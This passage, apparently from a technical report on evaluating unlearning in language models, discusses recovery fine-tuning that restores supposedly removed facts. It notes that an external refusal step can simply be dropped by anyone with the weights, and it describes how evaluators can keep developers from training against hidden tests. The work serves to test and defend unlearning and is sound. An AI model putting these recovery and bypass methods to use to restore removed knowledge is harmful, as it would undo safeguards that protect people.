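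A method can also resist one kind of recovery run but not others. Lee and colleagues compared their approach with RepNoise and with sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights where small changes hardly affect the output. Both were meant to resist relearning, but their resistance declined markedly as the recovery run grew from 40 to 500 updates. Tang and Khanna trained a version of QwQ to resist relearning, but it too lost its resistance when they tripled the learning rate.

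Claims of robustness can refer to different tests. The headline results of *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) concern robustness to forget sets four times as large and to four consecutive rounds of unlearning. This robustness is useful to a developer who receives regular deletion requests, but it is not evidence that forgotten facts would stay hidden after fine-tuning.

Other 2026 studies, such as those by Ataee and Triantafillou and by Chen and colleagues, include recovery runs on the forget set itself. Without a comparison model that was never trained on that set, these runs measure only how much training it takes to teach the facts again.

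Some methods also add a safeguard outside the weights. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines unlearning with a step that detects and refuses questions about forgotten subjects. Anyone who has the weights can leave out that step, so a tester should switch it off before the recovery run and score the model alone.

### What the evaluator should hold back

Developers need to know what they are supposed to remove and what kinds of attack count. They don't need the exact test. A reasonable division would be:

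| Tell the developer in advance | Hold back until the model is final |
|---|---|
| The facts or subject to remove | Which facts will go into the recovery set and which into the probe set |
| The types of recovery data allowed | The actual texts and questions |
| The largest computing budget an attacker may use | The learning rates, optimizers and lengths of the runs |
| The comparison models and the scoring rule | The wording of the probes and the wrong options |
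| That other checks will follow | The languages, prompts and levels of compression |

The split between recovery and probe facts matters most. If the developer knows the split, the unlearning method can treat the probe facts differently, and the test no longer shows what happened to the other facts. The evaluator should draw the split at random after receiving the model and preferably repeat the test with several splits.

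Each score the evaluator returns gives the developer information about the test, so after enough attempts the developer is in effect training against it, even if it is hidden. The evaluator can limit the number of submissions and reserve one set of recovery data and probes for a single final run. Publishing that set afterwards lets others check the result, but the next model then needs a new one.

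A developer about to pretrain a model could help build a much stronger test. The evaluator would invent two lists of novelists, assign each novelist a random home town, and give the developer only the first list to mix into the pretraining data. After pretraining, the developer would make the model unlearn that list. The evaluator would then fine-tune the model on half of the first list and ask it about the other half and about the second list.

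The model has never seen the second list, so its score there shows how much it gains from guessing and from practice with the questions. A clearly higher score on the half of the first list left out of the recovery fine-tuning would mean that those towns were still in the weights. The second list thus provides a baseline for pretrained facts without the need to train a second model that never saw them. The evaluator should reveal which novelists to unlearn only after pretraining, because otherwise the developer could leave them out of the pretraining data. Invented towns may still be easier to remove than knowledge with many connections to other subjects, so a test with real facts would still be needed.
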